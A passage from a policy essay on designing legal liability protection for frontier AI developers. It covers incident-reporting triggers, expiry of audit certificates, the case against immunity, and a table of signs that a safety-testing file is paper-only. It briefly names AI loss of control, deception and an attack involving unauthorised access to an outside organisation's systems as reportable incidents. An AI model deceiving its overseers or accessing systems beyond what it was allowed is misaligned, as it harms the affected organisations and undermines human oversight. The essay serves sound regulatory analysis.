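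Protection should also end if the company knew of a serious risk and did not report it. The drafter then has to define when a company knows something. OpenAI says the leaders who handled its July outage did not know about the warning signs from May. Counting only what senior managers know would reward a company for keeping them uninformed, but if any employee's worry counts, a company with thousands of staff can never be sure of its protection. A workable compromise is to count any information that reaches the safety team, the monitoring system or a formal channel for concerns.

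The deadline can be short, since the company only has to report what it already knows. The EPA allows 21 days for violations, and Anthropic's framework allows 15 days from when a developer discovers a critical safety incident or has reason to believe one occurred. But the framework defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control counts by itself only if it causes death or injury, and deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer that said nothing about an attack like the one on Hugging Face might therefore keep its protection. A better trigger for a documentation defence would include any unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems.

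Updating the documentation raises a similar problem, because a developer may decide for itself that nothing important has changed, as SB 3444 would have allowed. Anthropic's framework would require a new system card when a model is materially more capable than its predecessors in one of the main risk areas, or when a comparable model has materially weaker safeguards. The second trigger is valuable because removing a filter can make a model more dangerous even if the model itself hasn't changed.

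The last question is how much protection a company should lose for a breach. A statute could remove protection only from claims connected with the breach, rather than copy Utah's all-or-nothing rule. The company should have to prove that there was no connection. If it missed a test for biological risks, it could probably prove this in a case about a cyberattack, but not in a case about a biological weapon.

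### When protection expires

A fixed term is easy to administer because everyone knows when a one-year certificate expires, but the developer might change the model the week after receiving it. *Frontier AI Auditing* would make an audit's conclusions valid only while their assumptions hold. Each certificate would name the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it, and a material change would suspend or downgrade the certificate until someone reviewed it. The paper acknowledges that there is no agreed threshold for a material change, and that AI developers may change their products far more often than other regulated companies do, sometimes in ways that are hard to see.

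Different parts of a company also change at different speeds. The paper suggests reviewing governance and safety culture once or twice a year, checking releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring the model's behaviour continuously and automatically. A statute could end protection after a year or at the first material change, whichever came sooner. The annual limit would ensure that protection ended even if nobody reported a change.

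The drafter also has to specify the date on which compliance is judged. Suppose a developer releases a model in March with a valid certificate, lets the certificate lapse the following March, and faces a claim over an accident that June. It seems fair to protect the decision to release the model, since the developer had done the required work at the time. The developer should have no protection for continuing to sell the model or failing to warn customers after the certificate lapsed. This distinction matters most for models with downloadable weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies but can still publish warnings about them.

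A legislature can also put an end date on the whole defence. Roll Call reported that the June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked certain state laws for only three years. A documentation defence could also expire unless legislators renewed it. The statute could require the regulator to publish how many companies claimed protection, what their tests found and how often audits found documentation that didn't match a company's practice. The usual objection, that companies need stable rules to justify long investments, is weaker for developers that release new models every few months.

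### The case for no protection

All these conditions are difficult to draft and expensive to check, which is an argument against offering protection. A legislature can instead get companies to test by making paper-only files more costly. Suppose a statute required a company without genuine test records to prove that testing would not have found the defect, and claimants then won 80% of cases against paper-only files. With no protection for anyone, the paper-only file would cost the developer $81 million and real testing would cost $40.4 million, so the developer would test. Injured people would keep all their claims.

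The EU takes roughly this approach in its new rule that presumes a defect when a company withholds court-ordered evidence. Casper and colleagues similarly propose requiring documentation by law. Developers' support for SB 315 also suggests that legislators may not need to offer immunity in return for documentation.

The best reply is that lawsuits cannot always give developers a reason to test. Claimants may be unable to trace a cyberattack to a particular model, or the harm may far exceed what the developer could pay. Raising claimants' win rate would change little in either case. But offering immunity wouldn't help much either, because a company that expects to pay nothing has no reason to earn immunity by testing. These cases call for compulsory testing before release, with penalties that apply whether or not an accident occurs.

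Protection is easier to justify when the threat of lawsuits would drive a very beneficial product off the market, as some people fear with vaccines. Frontier AI developers have kept releasing models without immunity, so anyone who makes this argument for AI should have to show which useful models the threat of lawsuits has kept off the market.

The self-policing studies suggest a more limited case for protection, since they found less pollution where environmental audits were kept confidential. A legislature could try something similar for AI by barring the state from using a promptly disclosed test result to increase a fine, while still letting injured people use the result in court.

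### Signs of a paper-only file

Under any of these rules, a judge or regulator must eventually tell real testing from paperwork. A single file with no bad results proves little. In the example, 92% of honest tests find no defect, because most models have none and testing sometimes misses the defects that exist. A long series of clean files is more suspicious. If a developer honestly tested 40 such models with unrelated defects, the chance of finding nothing in any of them would be less than 4%.

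Other signs are visible in one file, though most of them can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What to ask for | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The company wrote up its tests after it decided to release the model | File histories and minutes of the decision | Staff tidied up notes they had made at the time |
| The file has summaries but no raw results | Logs, test questions and the code that ran the tests | The company keeps hazardous biological material under stricter security |
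| Large claims rest on little spending | Computing records, staff hours and invoices | The company reused tests it had built for an earlier model |
| Danger thresholds have no numbers, or moved after the results came in | Earlier drafts of the thresholds | Researchers found a better measure |
| The tested version differs from the one on sale | Version numbers and deployment records | The change was trivial, and someone recorded why |
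| The text matches the file for another model | The other file | The company followed the same procedure for both |
| The company changed auditors after a critical report | Both audit contracts and the earlier report | The first auditor lacked the necessary expertise |
| Staff messages contain warnings that the file omits | Chat records, monitoring alerts and interviews | Someone investigated the warning and closed it |

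The omitted warning is probably the most telling of these, because it shows what the company knew. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found formal compliance procedures coexisting with the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japanese nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. A file produced that way may contain no false statements and still omit the danger that people are worried about, because the procedure everyone followed didn't cover it.

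A judge or regulator who reads only the file will not discover this. They can instead take a warning in a message or a monitoring alert and check whether it reached the person who approved the release. They can also pick a test from the file and trace it back to the computing bill and the employee who ran it. TÜV Rheinland never made the equivalent check on PIP's invoices. With software, the regulator can also ask the employee to rerun the test on the same version of the model and compare the result with the file, which is rarely possible in a factory.
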